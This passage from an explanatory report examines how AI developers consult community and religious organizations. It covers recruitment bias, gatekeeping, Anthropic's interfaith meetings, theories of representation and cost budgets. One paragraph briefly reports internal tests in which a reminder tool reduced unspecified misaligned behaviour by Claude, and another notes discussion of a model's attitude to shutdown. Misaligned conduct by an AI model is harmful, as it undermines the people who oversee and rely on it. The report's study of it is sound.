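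Programs trained on the activists' labels also scored higher than those trained on the workers' labels, about 91 out of 100 compared with 86. But Waseem tested each program on labels from the group that had trained it, so the scores do not show which group was right. The activists had labelled more tweets as harmless, which makes their labels easier to predict. Unlike the workers, they could also skip tweets they were unsure about. And Waseem does not say that the activists came through organizations, so the difference may reflect their knowledge of the subject more than how he found them.

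Activists can have their own biases. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* describes a finding that a program trained on expert labels flagged tweets in a style associated with Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as those in a style associated with white Americans. A group that is good at recognizing one kind of harm may misjudge people outside its own community.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares members of a targeted group with outsiders, regardless of how researchers recruited them. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Because the direction of the difference depends on the group, a developer cannot correct for a missing group simply by making a model more cautious.

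These studies show that answers can vary with people's identity and experience, and the health surveys show that where people are recruited can matter even among those who share an identity. The same is probably true of questions about AI. But none of these studies measures the effect of recruiting through an organization, and the size of that effect is unknown.

### When organizations fail to reach people

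Organizations do not always reach the people they exist to help. *Comparing Social Media and In-Person Recruitment* describes a trial in southeastern Michigan whose researchers tried to recruit young people from sexual and gender minorities who used drugs or alcohol. They approached AIDS service organizations, community centres, shelters, youth groups and churches, but recruited no one through them. Online advertising worked much better. The researchers suggest that young people may have feared being identified as drug users if they came forward in person.

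The same could happen with farmworkers who fear their employer. A parish hall may feel safer to them than a stranger's website, but neighbours can see who goes in, and other members may find out what they say. Someone who would speak freely online under a made-up name might say nothing at the hall, or stay at home.

### Ways to reduce the bias

Researchers can make a community sample more varied by setting targets and recruiting in different kinds of places. *White, Tall, Top, Masculine, Muscular*, a study of young sexual minority men's experiences on mobile apps, drew on interviews from four parts of the United States. The researchers set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region, and recruited in shops, cafés, places of worship and parks as well as bars. They included people living up to 80 miles from each site. A developer could similarly recruit workers through a union, a parish, a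 legal-aid charity and a sports club, since each would miss some workers but probably not all the same ones.

Asking members to bring non-members can extend an organization's reach, but it still favours people with many acquaintances. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* notes this bias in methods that rely on participants' contacts. A farmworker who knows nobody outside the farm is unlikely to be invited.

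A developer can also measure the bias by asking people in a random survey whether they have ties to any relevant organization, much as the British survey asked men about visits to gay venues. In the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 farmworkers would include about 300 members and 700 nonmembers. That is easily enough to detect a 20-point difference in their support for a rule, and the survey would provide every number needed to calculate the coverage error. A developer that already pays for a representative survey could add the question at little cost, but it would need to survey many more people if the community was small.

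## Who speaks for a community, and who decides that?

Even if an organization reaches the right people, their views may never get to the developer. At four points, gatekeepers decide which views go further. The developer picks the organizations, and each organization picks the people who take part. Staff then turn what those people say into a summary, a rule or a grading criterion. Finally, the developer decides what to keep.

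Suppose a developer wants to know what a chatbot should tell farmworkers who haven't been paid. It writes to a union it has heard of and overlooks the local parish. The union sends an organizer who speaks good English. The organizer describes a worker who could lose a cabin along with a job, and a researcher summarizes this as "users may fear retaliation." The developer already has a rule about retaliation, so it changes nothing. Everyone has acted reasonably, but the chatbot's advice still won't account for the worker's housing.

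Small biases at each point multiply. Suppose a convenient view, one that suits everyone involved, has a 90% chance of getting past each of four points, and an awkward view has a 70% chance. If the points are independent, the convenient view reaches the model 66% of the time (0.9^4) and the awkward one 24% of the time (0.7^4). Few people would notice the difference at a single point, but overall the convenient view is almost three times as likely to get through. If one point gave both views a 90% chance, the awkward view's overall chance would rise only to 31%.

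### Anthropic's religious consultations

Anthropic's talks with religious thinkers involved all four kinds of choice, although the company seems to have invited most guests as individuals rather than as delegates of an organization. In autumn 2025, Christopher Olah, a co-founder who leads research on the inner workings of the company's models, began contacting thinkers of different faiths. Dozens of scholars from around the world came to private meetings over the following months, according to The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports talks with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

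At the Vatican in May, Olah (2026) described the questions AI raises as ones that religious traditions "have carried for millennia". Anthropic had already asked people from various traditions to comment on Claude's constitution while writing it. Those exchanges grew into a research project on "moral formation", or how a person, or perhaps a model, develops a good character.

The invitations went out partly through personal networks. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes how two participants were invited. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who directs the advisory organization AI and Faith, received an email. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names. Asking for names is quick and often finds thoughtful guests, but it tends to find people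 who know each other.

Most of the participants whose names are public already worked on technology. Cootsona's organization advises technology companies. Rabbi Mois Navon is a former computer engineer who wrote a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher, leads an initiative on ethics and AI at the University of Notre Dame. People who talk to journalists may not be typical of the whole group, and the guests also included an apostle, one of the most senior leaders in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Still, the pattern resembles the screening in Collective Constitutional AI, which admitted only people who already followed the subject. Such guests need less explanation, but they may not know what worries a congregation whose members have never used a chatbot.

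Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist from the Baha'i community, attended a two-day meeting in April with theologians, ethicists and other investors. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), Nicholas suggests that the questions discussed there can point investors to opportunities. Nicholas does not claim to speak for other Baha'is. Baha'is elect their governing institutions, so a developer who wanted an official position could have asked those institutions for one. A conversation with an individual member can be just as interesting, but it does not establish the community's official position.

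### The March 2026 meeting

On 30 and 31 March 2026, Anthropic hosted about 15 Christians at its San Francisco headquarters. A Washington Post article reprinted by Beliefnet (2026) calls them leaders from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business. Cootsona, in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, calls the other attendees scholars. This slight difference matters because a church can authorize a bishop or an elected moderator to state its position, while a professor usually has no such authority. Cootsona also mentions that several attendees came from AI and Faith, which is a noticeable share of a small group.

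At least one guest, Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley who has written about faith and technology, had earlier contributed to drafting the constitution, according to Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026). Inviting McGuire back gave the company someone who knew the document, though a newcomer might have been more likely to question its basic approach.

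The group discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and what attitude it should take to being shut off. They also considered whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". Participants told Scientific American that the purpose was to help refine the constitution. Sullivan said that staff first explained the models in everyday language and the guests then responded.

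The New York Times reports that Anthropic also used its consultations to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Many of the 20 thinkers the newspaper interviewed arrived sceptical and left prepared to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were convinced. They may have heard good arguments, but if a company persuades its guests and then asks for their advice, part of what it hears will be its own view. Asking for opinions both before and after, as STELA did, would show how large that part is.

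It was also unclear who would interpret the discussion and what would follow. Green told Scientific American that the people in the room were keen to listen, but that there was "a question of what do we do with this information". Cootsona came to think that there is no single room where people make the decisions about AI, and was unsure what it would mean for Anthropic to follow all of AI and Faith's advice. Scientific American reported that the company seemed to get better at running the meetings. By late April, the company had expanded the group to include Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians.

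### Confidentiality

Many participants in the wider series of meetings had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research. The New York Times reports that the company also wanted important parts of many conversations to stay confidential. Anthropic later lifted the agreements. In his account of the March meeting, Cootsona mentions the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what they heard but not who said it or who else was there.

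A company has ordinary reasons to ask guests to sign a confidentiality agreement, because it can then show them unpublished results and they can speak frankly about their own churches. But secrecy prevents representatives from consulting the people they might represent. A rabbi who hears a surprising claim about a model's inner states cannot ask the congregation what it thinks. If the company later lifts the agreement, the rabbi can explain what happened, but the company will already have heard the rabbi's opinion without the congregation's.

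### The reminder experiment

Anthropic has described how it used one idea from the consultations. In a session with scholars who study neuroscience and character, participants kept returning to the role of other people in moral development. A mentor, for example, can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Staff wondered whether a model could benefit from something similar.

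Researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Anthropic reports that Claude used the tool just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though the announcement gives no figures.

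The researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from pausing. They could find out by giving another copy of the model a tool that returns an unrelated message of the same length. If that copy improved just as much, the content of the reminder would not matter.

The experiment shows that a consultation can produce a usable idea. The tool helps Claude act on commitments that Anthropic had already chosen, and Anthropic could measure the result with its existing tests. Anthropic would have no such test for a proposal to change one of those commitments. A researcher who keeps whatever improves the scores is therefore likely to favor advice on how to make a model follow its values over advice on what those values should be.

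### The Faith-AI Covenant

In a separate series of talks, the Faith-AI Covenant, an outside body chooses the organizations instead of the developer. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, organizes the talks. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* reports that the alliance dates from 2018 and works with religious leaders on extremism, human trafficking and child protection. Its main partner in the project is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later entered British politics.

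The first roundtable took place in New York in April 2026, with representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, the religious participants included people from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Sikh Coalition, the Baha'i International Community and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. These organizations have offices and members or followers, so a believer who disagrees with what a delegate said at least knows where to object.

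Paris Guardian's *IAFSC organises meeting tomorrow for 'Faith and AI Compass Covenant' initiative* announced another meeting in Paris on 26 June, to be chaired by Shields and the alliance's chief executive. Nairobi was on the original list of cities, and Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) describes Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders discussing young people's well-being, radicalization and the place of African languages and values in AI systems. Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported on 3 December that what the alliance counts as the fourth roundtable was scheduled for the next day in Singapore.

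Shields hopes that the talks will lead to a set of norms or principles that companies agree to follow. This is difficult because religious communities have different priorities, as Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis remarked after the first meeting. A list that every delegation can sign will probably leave out subjects they disagree on, just as the voting method in Collective Constitutional AI left out divisive statements. Such a list could still help developers with child protection, where agreement is likely, but it would be little help with abortion or assisted dying.

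Faith leaders also have interests of their own. In *Why faith leaders must be at the table*, an opinion piece for a Kenyan newspaper, Al Marzouqi points out that many young Africans now ask AI questions they once took to parents, teachers, pastors, imams and elders. Pastors and imams are worth consulting because they know what young people used to ask them, but they also stand to lose their role as advisers if a chatbot answers well. A teenager with a question about sex or doubt may prefer a chatbot because it is not an elder, and a developer is unlikely to learn that from a roundtable of elders.

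### Do such talks distort religion?

The most fundamental criticism is about how companies understand religion. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, argues in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) that many people think of a religion as a rule book. That idea suits religions built around scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Developers who look for moral principles to extract will therefore tend to favour those traditions and distort others, especially those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. A person whose religion consists largely of rituals and obligations to relatives may have no good answer when asked for its principles.

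The criticism applies most directly to plans to blend all traditions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Cootsona reports that at the March meeting, staff described an earlier discussion about what Claude should say to a user in despair. A Catholic had suggested reminding the person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had said the problem was attachment and cited the teaching that people have no soul. Someone suggested training Claude to combine the two answers, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

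A blended answer about whether people have souls might comfort neither a Catholic nor a Buddhist, since few believers hold a view in between. Claude could instead ask what the person believes, or give each answer to the users it suits. Both options require the developer to decide when a chatbot should bring up religion. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* raises the related concern that when traditions conflict, the model reconciles them before the user sees anything. The user then gets one answer and cannot tell which tradition's view was set aside.

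Participants and the company have responded to some of these criticisms. Sullivan found Anthropic's engagement with religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies, and compared the atmosphere to a good college campus. Anthropic says the work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview". It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, and mainly asks its guests how good character forms. A Hindu scholar can explain how people become honest without reducing Hinduism to a list, so this approach avoids part of Keane's objection.

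But the reply does not remove the objection. "Moral formation" is itself a familiar term in Christian thought, and other traditions may not treat character as a separate subject. Some believers also reject drawing on all viewpoints equally, because they hold that one faith is true. Anthropic adopted this approach before most of these meetings, and the participants could not overturn it. A commercial chatbot for users of every faith probably needs some such approach, but it is not neutral. Outsiders also cannot easily check how broad the consultation was, because the company does not list the traditions it consulted.

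Other critics doubt the whole exercise. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that it was a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that the discussions assume companies will build these systems. Some of the Christians at the March meeting had wondered whether Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, was looking for political allies. All four participants who spoke to the Washington Post left believing Anthropic's interest was genuine, and Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing".

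The attendees' testimony deserves some weight because they saw the staff at work. But it comes only from people who accepted the invitation, and those who refused because they suspected a publicity exercise had no chance to be persuaded otherwise. In Scientific American, the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz offers the more practical standard of judging companies by their actions and incentives, whatever their intentions. Baker's objection and the Cosmos Institute's would apply even if Anthropic were entirely sincere. The institute wanted Anthropic to ask participants from the traditions what Claude's users should remain able to do for themselves. Anthropic chose the subject of the meetings, and inviting different people would not have made up for leaving that question out.

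### When can an unelected person speak for others?

Political theorists have long studied this problem outside AI, because charities, activists and celebrities often speak for people who never chose them. Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that representation begins when someone claims to stand for others, rather than with an election, and that the claim may then succeed or fail.

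Saward breaks such a claim into five parts. A *maker* presents a *subject* as standing for an *object*, which is a picture of some group. The *referent* is the real people in that group, and the *audience* is those who hear the claim. In Anthropic's announcement, the company is the maker, the invited scholars are the subject, and the object is the "wisdom traditions", pictured as stores of careful thought about character. The referent is billions of actual believers, and the audience is the public. The scholars need not have claimed anything. In Saward's terms, Keane's criticism concerns the gap between the object, a picture of religion, and the referent, the people who practise it.

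Saward argues that a claim to speak for a group becomes democratically acceptable when the people it concerns accept it under conditions where they could reasonably have refused, which requires them to know about it. Most Sikhs have probably never heard that anyone spoke about Sikh ideas at an AI company, so the company can't take their silence as either acceptance or objection.

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), Laura Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives can be legitimate if they give a voice to people whom a decision affects, and if those people can authorize them and hold them to account. Members can hold an organization to account by leaving, withholding their dues or publicly contradicting its leaders. Montanaro warns that the people who hold this power may not be the people affected. A farmworkers' charity that depends on city donors has to keep those donors satisfied,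 while farmworkers who dislike its position have no funding to withdraw. In a private consultation, the company running it may be the only body able to reward or drop a speaker, by deciding whom to invite next time.

By this test, the Sikh Coalition has a better claim to speak for Sikhs than an individual scholar, as long as ordinary Sikhs can find out what it said and object. The organizations in Samiksha declined to make such a claim, warning that their experience could not replace input from users.

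In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticizes listeners who defer to whichever member of a marginalized group happens to be present. The habit comes from the sound idea that people who live with a problem know things about it that others don't. But schools, employers and immigration systems have already decided which members of the group get into a room where companies or governments ask for advice. A listener who defers to them may feel humble but still hasn't heard from the people outside. Deference also burdens the person who receives it, who must answer for millions of others.

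Táíwò does not conclude that companies should ignore such people. He prefers what he calls a constructive approach, which measures success by what changes outside the room. His example is Flint, Michigan. Officials there insisted that the tap water was safe, and residents worked with scientists to test it and prove that it contained lead. An AI developer could similarly give a farmworkers' association the means to test a chatbot and publish the results, so that the association depends less on the developer's willingness to listen.

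### Do organizations speak for their worse-off members?

These theories do not establish how often representatives neglect the people they claim to speak for. The best evidence on advocacy groups is in political scientist Dara Strolovitch's *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), which draws on a survey of 286 national US organizations that represented women, racial minorities or poor people, and on 40 interviews with their officers.

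Strolovitch compared how active organizations were on issues that affected most of their constituents, an advantaged subgroup, or a disadvantaged subgroup. For women's organizations, affirmative action in higher education mainly affected an advantaged subgroup, while welfare reform mainly affected a disadvantaged one. The organizations were much more active on issues affecting advantaged subgroups, even when those affecting disadvantaged subgroups involved about as many people. Officers often described the advantaged subgroups' issues as common to everybody and the disadvantaged subgroups' issues as narrow. Many sincerely believed they were speaking for their weakest members and expected that gains for some would eventually help the rest.

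If the same is true of the organizations that AI developers consult, a migrants' association may say more about university admission than about people without papers, and a congregation's leaders may say little about its gay members. In a tradition that ordains only men, a developer who consults only clergy will hear only from men. The survey is more than 20 years old and concerns lobbying, where an organization has to choose which issues to pursue. Answering a developer's questions takes less effort, so the neglect may be smaller when the developer asks directly about the most disadvantaged members. It may well be larger when the developer lets the organization choose the topics.

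Much more evidence comes from development projects. For decades, governments and aid agencies have given villages money and let residents decide how to spend it. Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed about 500 studies of such projects for the World Bank in *Localizing Development* (2013). Participants tended to be male, richer, better educated, higher in social status and better connected politically. Elite capture, in which better-placed members of a group take control of a process meant for everyone, was worse in places that were poor, remote or very unequal, or where few people could read.

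Mansuri and Rao distinguish participation that people organize themselves from participation that an outside agency induces. Induced participation often follows the agency's timetable, and people learn to say what will bring funding. Almost all consultation by AI developers is induced. Their review found that participation works better when a higher authority supervises it, responds to complaints and stays involved for years. Few developers do this for the organizations they consult, and a developer that did would gain even more control over who speaks.

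Leaders who decide on a community's behalf do not always favour their own interests, though. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, tested ways of choosing poor households for a cash payment in 640 Indonesian villages. In some villages everyone could attend the meeting that ranked households, and in others only local leaders did. The study found no sign that leaders favoured their relatives when they decided alone. Neighbours already knew who was poor and would soon see who got the money, so favouritism would have been easy to spot. Community members cannot check a spokesperson who meets with an AI developer in the same way, because they do not know what the spokesperson said and cannot see any effect.

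### Safeguards

Consulting several organizations for each community protects against gaps in what any one of them knows. If each has a 50% chance of leaving out some experience, and the omissions are independent, three organizations will all leave it out only 12.5% of the time. The Samiksha researchers learned that health organizations disagreed about reassurance and accuracy, which they could not have learned by asking only one. But the organizations Strolovitch studied all tended to neglect the same kind of member. Three national bodies led by graduates may all miss the same experience, and adding a fourth such body would help little. A small tenants' group or an association of former members would be more likely to fill the gap.

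Issuing an open call alongside invitations lets in people whom the developer's contacts do not know, but people with time and strong opinions respond most. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, examined the minutes of open planning meetings in 97 towns around Boston. Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners, and they opposed new housing far more than the public did. An open call is therefore useful for finding missing arguments, but not for measuring how many people in the community hold each view. Comparing the people who answer with those invited would also show whom the developer's network had missed.

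A developer can publish who it asked and who refused. This takes little effort and lets outsiders notice, for example, that a list contains five theologians and no youth worker. The refusals matter as much as the names, since an organization that declines may have the strongest objection. If some people need anonymity, the developer can instead publish the type of organization and the number of refusals.

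Evidence that publicity reduces capture comes mainly from public spending. In the early 1990s, Ugandan primary schools received on average only 13% of a government grant meant for them, because local officials kept most of it. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that the schools' share rose to more than 80% by 2001, after newspapers began to publish the amounts. Other reforms in the same years probably explain some of the improvement. Head teachers could check the published amount against what had arrived, but a congregation has no similar record for checking its leader's summary of its views.

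A developer could ask members to check the summary of a meeting. Qualitative researchers often send participants a draft and ask whether it is right. David Thomas reviewed this practice in 2017 and found little evidence that it improved the findings, partly because few participants reply and those who do seldom ask for major changes. A lack of replies may mean that the summary is accurate or that nobody read it. A more demanding check is to ask members who were not at the meeting. Suppose a spokesperson reports that 90% of members support a rule, and the developer asks 20 members chosen at random from the membership list. If the report is right, there is only about a 1% chance that six or more will disagree. That many disagreements would be a strong reason to ask further questions, and the check takes 20 short phone calls.

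Phoning an organization's members to check on its spokesperson can fail if the organization controls the calls. In an experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages, Benjamin Olken (2007) found that government audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to monitor the work had little effect on average, and helped only where local elites could not easily take control of the monitoring. The person who phones the members should therefore not work for the spokesperson, and someone outside the AI developer should check what it does with the answers.

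Recording dissent means writing down the views that lost, the reasons for them, and roughly how many people held them. This protects against staff who leave out a disagreement to produce a simple rule. In the meeting of unpaid farmworkers described earlier, the record would show that some members still wanted every worker to complain at once. A developer could then test whether the chatbot treats a user with that view fairly, even though it follows the majority by default.

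People have to express dissent before anyone can record it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing others in the room give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Disagreeing with one's own priest is much more personal than judging lines, so the pressure to conform may be greater in a congregation. Organizers can reduce this pressure by holding a secret vote. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) compared secret ballots with consultation meetings in 250 Afghan villages that were choosing development projects, and found that local elites had more influence over the result when villages decided at meetings.

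## What does it cost in money and time, and who is paid?

Phoning members, holding secret ballots and consulting three organizations instead of one all take time. Most of the expense of recruiting through a community organization comes from building the relationship beforehand and running the sessions afterwards. Recruitment can look very cheap because a notice in a charity's newsletter costs almost nothing. Published cost figures tend to leave out the relationship-building and the sessions, and the organization often bears part of that expense without pay.

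### Finding a partner

Kim and colleagues reviewed 37 projects that involved outsiders in building AI systems. Twenty-two recruited at least some participants through organizations, 17 through channels such as advertising and social media, ten through personal contacts and six at events, with some projects using several routes. The figure of 22 overstates the role of community organizations because it includes universities, employers and some crowdwork platforms. Kim and colleagues chose projects to cover a wide range of methods, so the counts do not show how common each method is among AI projects generally.

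The five researchers interviewed had all relied heavily on people they already knew. Approaching organizations with no previous connection worked less well. One interviewee's close colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. When an organization does not reply, the researcher seldom finds out whether its staff are busy or distrust the university. Another interviewee said that an unexpected offer of payment can look like "weird marketing research", but also pointed out that a researcher who contacts only familiar groups will keep hearing from people with the same interests. A developer that wants a wider range of organizations has to budget for sending many emails that get no reply.

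One researcher found projects with community partners harder to fund than work on "defense and security", and had to raise money for the partners as well. Another said that a project should pay the participants, the community organization's staff and the organization itself, including for coordination.

Formalities can take even longer than fundraising. Universities generally require an ethics committee to approve research on people, and one interviewee left out an affected group because approval and other logistics might have added years to the study. A company can set up its own committee, like the Google DeepMind one that approved STELA, but it still has to arrange the meetings and field tests that a partnership requires. Some interviewees also lacked the skills for this work. Two had been on teams that split into a technical group and a community group, so the people building the system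 had little contact with the people it was for.

Working with a community organization takes less money and time once a relationship exists. One interviewee described senior researchers who keep up contacts with many non-profits and find suitable projects for students. Another interviewee was introduced to many local groups through working with one organization. The first project with an organization is therefore likely to be the most expensive, and a developer that consults a different organization each time pays that higher cost every time.

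This account comes only from researchers. For the organizations' side, *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on 14 AI projects from within non-profits, international organizations or government services, in areas such as health, farming and humanitarian aid. The organizations had put in a great deal of work and expertise, but their goals often gave way to those of funders and technical partners. Many interviewees had expected a tool they could use, but only two of the 14 projects had produced one, although some were still under way. Three of Kim and colleagues' five researchers similarly reported that organizations were no longer using what the researchers had built for them.

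Lin and colleagues' interviewees still tended to see value in the reduced results. They may also have gained in other ways, since the researchers in the other study mentioned benefits such as funding, standing with governments and better data collection. But an organization that depends on grants has a reason to stay positive about projects that funders like. The interviewees wanted to join while partners are still choosing the problem, and to lead the work jointly. This would cost more, because a developer would have to pay organizations for time spent on ideas it might then drop.

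### The price of recruiting one person

Health researchers have measured recruitment costs more carefully than AI developers have. *Recruiting Participants for Population Health Intervention Research* (Wasfi, Poirier Stephens and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods used to recruit people in Montreal, Saskatoon and Vancouver for a study of urban change and health. In total, 1,791 people completed at least one questionnaire. Recruiting each of these participants cost US$3.97 through partners' newsletters, $11.57 through Facebook advertising and $83.30 through letters. These figures include materials, distribution and staff time, but not the prizes and gift cards that participants could receive.

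Partners' channels also brought in the youngest participants, whose average age was 35, and the largest share with household incomes below 50,000 Canadian dollars (40%). This seems to support the claim that organizations reach people others miss, but the channels included university mailing lists, so some of these young, low-income participants were probably students.

The $3.97 includes two hours of staff time for each message a partner sent, but not the years the partner may have spent building a list of people who open its emails. A developer who pays only for the message uses that work for free.

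*Snowballing*, in which participants recruit people they know, is another cheap method. In *Nominal Versus Realized Costs of Recruiting and Retaining a National Sample*, a study of sexual minority adolescents in the United States, each participant recruited this way cost $26.31, including the first survey, compared with $29.15 for each one recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. But finding 100 participants would take about 70 days by snowballing and 15 by advertising. A union that asks members to bring non-members should allow for a similar delay.

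Two other studies suggest that such prices are easy to misread because they can omit some of the costs of recruiting. *Recruiting people facing social disadvantage*, a report on a New Zealand study of free medicines, excludes the cost of visits to build relationships with community organizations and health providers. The researchers left it out because all three of their recruitment methods needed those visits. That makes sense for comparing the methods, but anyone who used the published price to plan a new project would budget too little. According to *The Role of Social Media in Enhancing Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a review, only five of 20 studies with itemized costs included the cost of the staff who did the recruiting.

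The same review found that social media was the cheapest method in only four of 19 studies, but several of the 19 gave no price for social media. Prices varied widely among the studies that gave both. One study paid $18 per participant on social media and $635 by traditional methods, while another paid $593 on social media and $356 by traditional methods.

Strict entry conditions also raise the cost of recruitment. *Recruitment of men to a multi-centre diabetes prevention trial* reports an average of 31 Australian dollars for each man screened and 594 for each man enrolled, so the researchers screened about 19 men for every one they enrolled. A football club's online promotion cost 1,561 dollars and brought in about five men to screen. Supporters may have trusted the club, but few wanted to join a diabetes trial. Similarly, a developer would pay more to find farmworkers who have recently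 had a wage dispute than to find farmworkers in general.

### A budget for 200 participants

Suppose a developer pays 200 people $150 each to spend two hours judging and discussing a chatbot's answers. STELA paid its participants the same amount for the same time. The budget below uses Wasfi and colleagues' recruitment prices for three of the routes and, for the fourth, the fee that Prolific charged companies in 2025, which was 42.8% of participants' pay.

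The other figures are assumptions. Ten organizations each bring 20 people and spend 20 hours on the project, and the developer spends ten hours building a relationship with each organization. The organizations' and developer's time costs $75 an hour, the same as the participants' time. Each organization's session also costs $300 for a room and food and $150 for childcare. Participants found by the other routes take part online.

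| Item | Community organizations | Facebook | Letters | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or platform fee | $794 | $2,314 | $16,660 | $12,840 |
| Participants' pay | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Organizations' time | $15,000 | – | – | – |
| Developer's time with organizations | $7,500 | – | – | – |
| Rooms and food | $3,000 | – | – | – |
| Childcare | $1,500 | – | – | – |
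| Total | $57,794 | $32,314 | $46,660 | $42,840 |

The table has no column for survey companies because they usually quote a price for each project. It also leaves out the costs of moderation and analysis because every route would need them. Wasfi and colleagues' prices date from 2017 and 2018, but raising them by a third to allow for inflation would not change the order of the four routes.

The organizational route has the lowest recruitment cost but the highest total cost, because its four extra items add $27,000, or $135 per participant. If the developer did not pay the organizations for their time, the total would fall to $42,794, almost exactly the cost of using Prolific, but the organizations would be giving an AI company $15,000 of unpaid work.

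If participants earned only $12 an hour, the minimum Prolific recommended in 2025, the Prolific route would cost $6,854 and the organizational route $32,594, nearly five times as much. The ratio is so high because the platform's fee falls with pay, while the cost of a room stays the same. Developers used to platform prices may therefore find organizations very expensive, even though part of the difference comes from how little platform workers earn.

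Working through organizations to estimate how common a view is costs even more than it looks from the totals. If members of the same organization resemble each other as much as in the earlier examples (ρ = 0.1), 200 people from ten organizations provide about as much information as 69 independent respondents. That comes to about $838 per independent respondent, compared with $214 for a participant on Prolific. The extra cost is easier to justify if the developer wants to find the range of views instead.

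### Three months or a year

Samiksha's health pilot took three months. A lottery and a full deliberation can take longer, as they did in a project in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. That project was about the county government's use of AI rather than the training of a model, but a developer that wanted a citizens' assembly would need to take similar steps.

The county council voted in July 2025 to hold the assembly, and the organizers planned to post invitations in February 2026 (The Herald, *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, 2026). The assembly met over three weekends between 2 May and early June (National Civic League, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*). The council recognized its work on 13 July, about a year after the vote (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, 2026).

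New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of participants as 40, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives it as 29. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains the difference. Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran the assembly, selected 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end.

To find participants, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters, 375 for each place. It also hand-delivered about 250 to social service organizations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Community organizations can therefore help with a lottery at little cost by passing invitations to people missing from the mailing lists, while leaving the selection to the lottery.

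The residents heard from specialists in technology, law and government, then worked in pairs and small groups. They acted out situations such as a 911 call in which an automated operator fails to detect that someone is having a heart attack. They voted anonymously, and recommendations needed at least 80% support to pass. Thirty-five passed, including one calling for the county to tell residents clearly when they are dealing with an AI system.

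A proposal that AI should help county employees but not replace an entire department or type of job received 79% of the vote. If all 29 people present voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have been enough to reach the threshold. Eleven of the 40 people selected were absent for the vote. Spending money to keep people involved, through higher pay or transport for instance, may therefore affect the result as well as attendance.

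Time was short even with three weekends. Jessica Rhodes, an elementary school behavioural specialist who opposes AI, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The organizers of a union hall meeting would face the same choice if workers who came to discuss a chatbot wanted to discuss whether the farm should use one at all.

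The year in Snohomish County and the three months in India are not directly comparable. The year includes about seven months between the council's vote and the planned invitations, while the three months exclude the earlier years in which Karya built its app, recruited its workers and began working with Microsoft. The ten-day Māori recording project also drew on existing relationships.

The projects also took very different amounts of participants' time. A representative of a Samiksha organization could contribute in an hour or so, while each Snohomish resident gave about 40 hours. A developer that releases several models a year could repeat something like the pilot between releases if its partners were already in place, but it could not set up a new assembly and get results in time for the next model. A constitution lasts longer than a single model, however, so a year may be acceptable for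 deciding what it should say.

### What people earned

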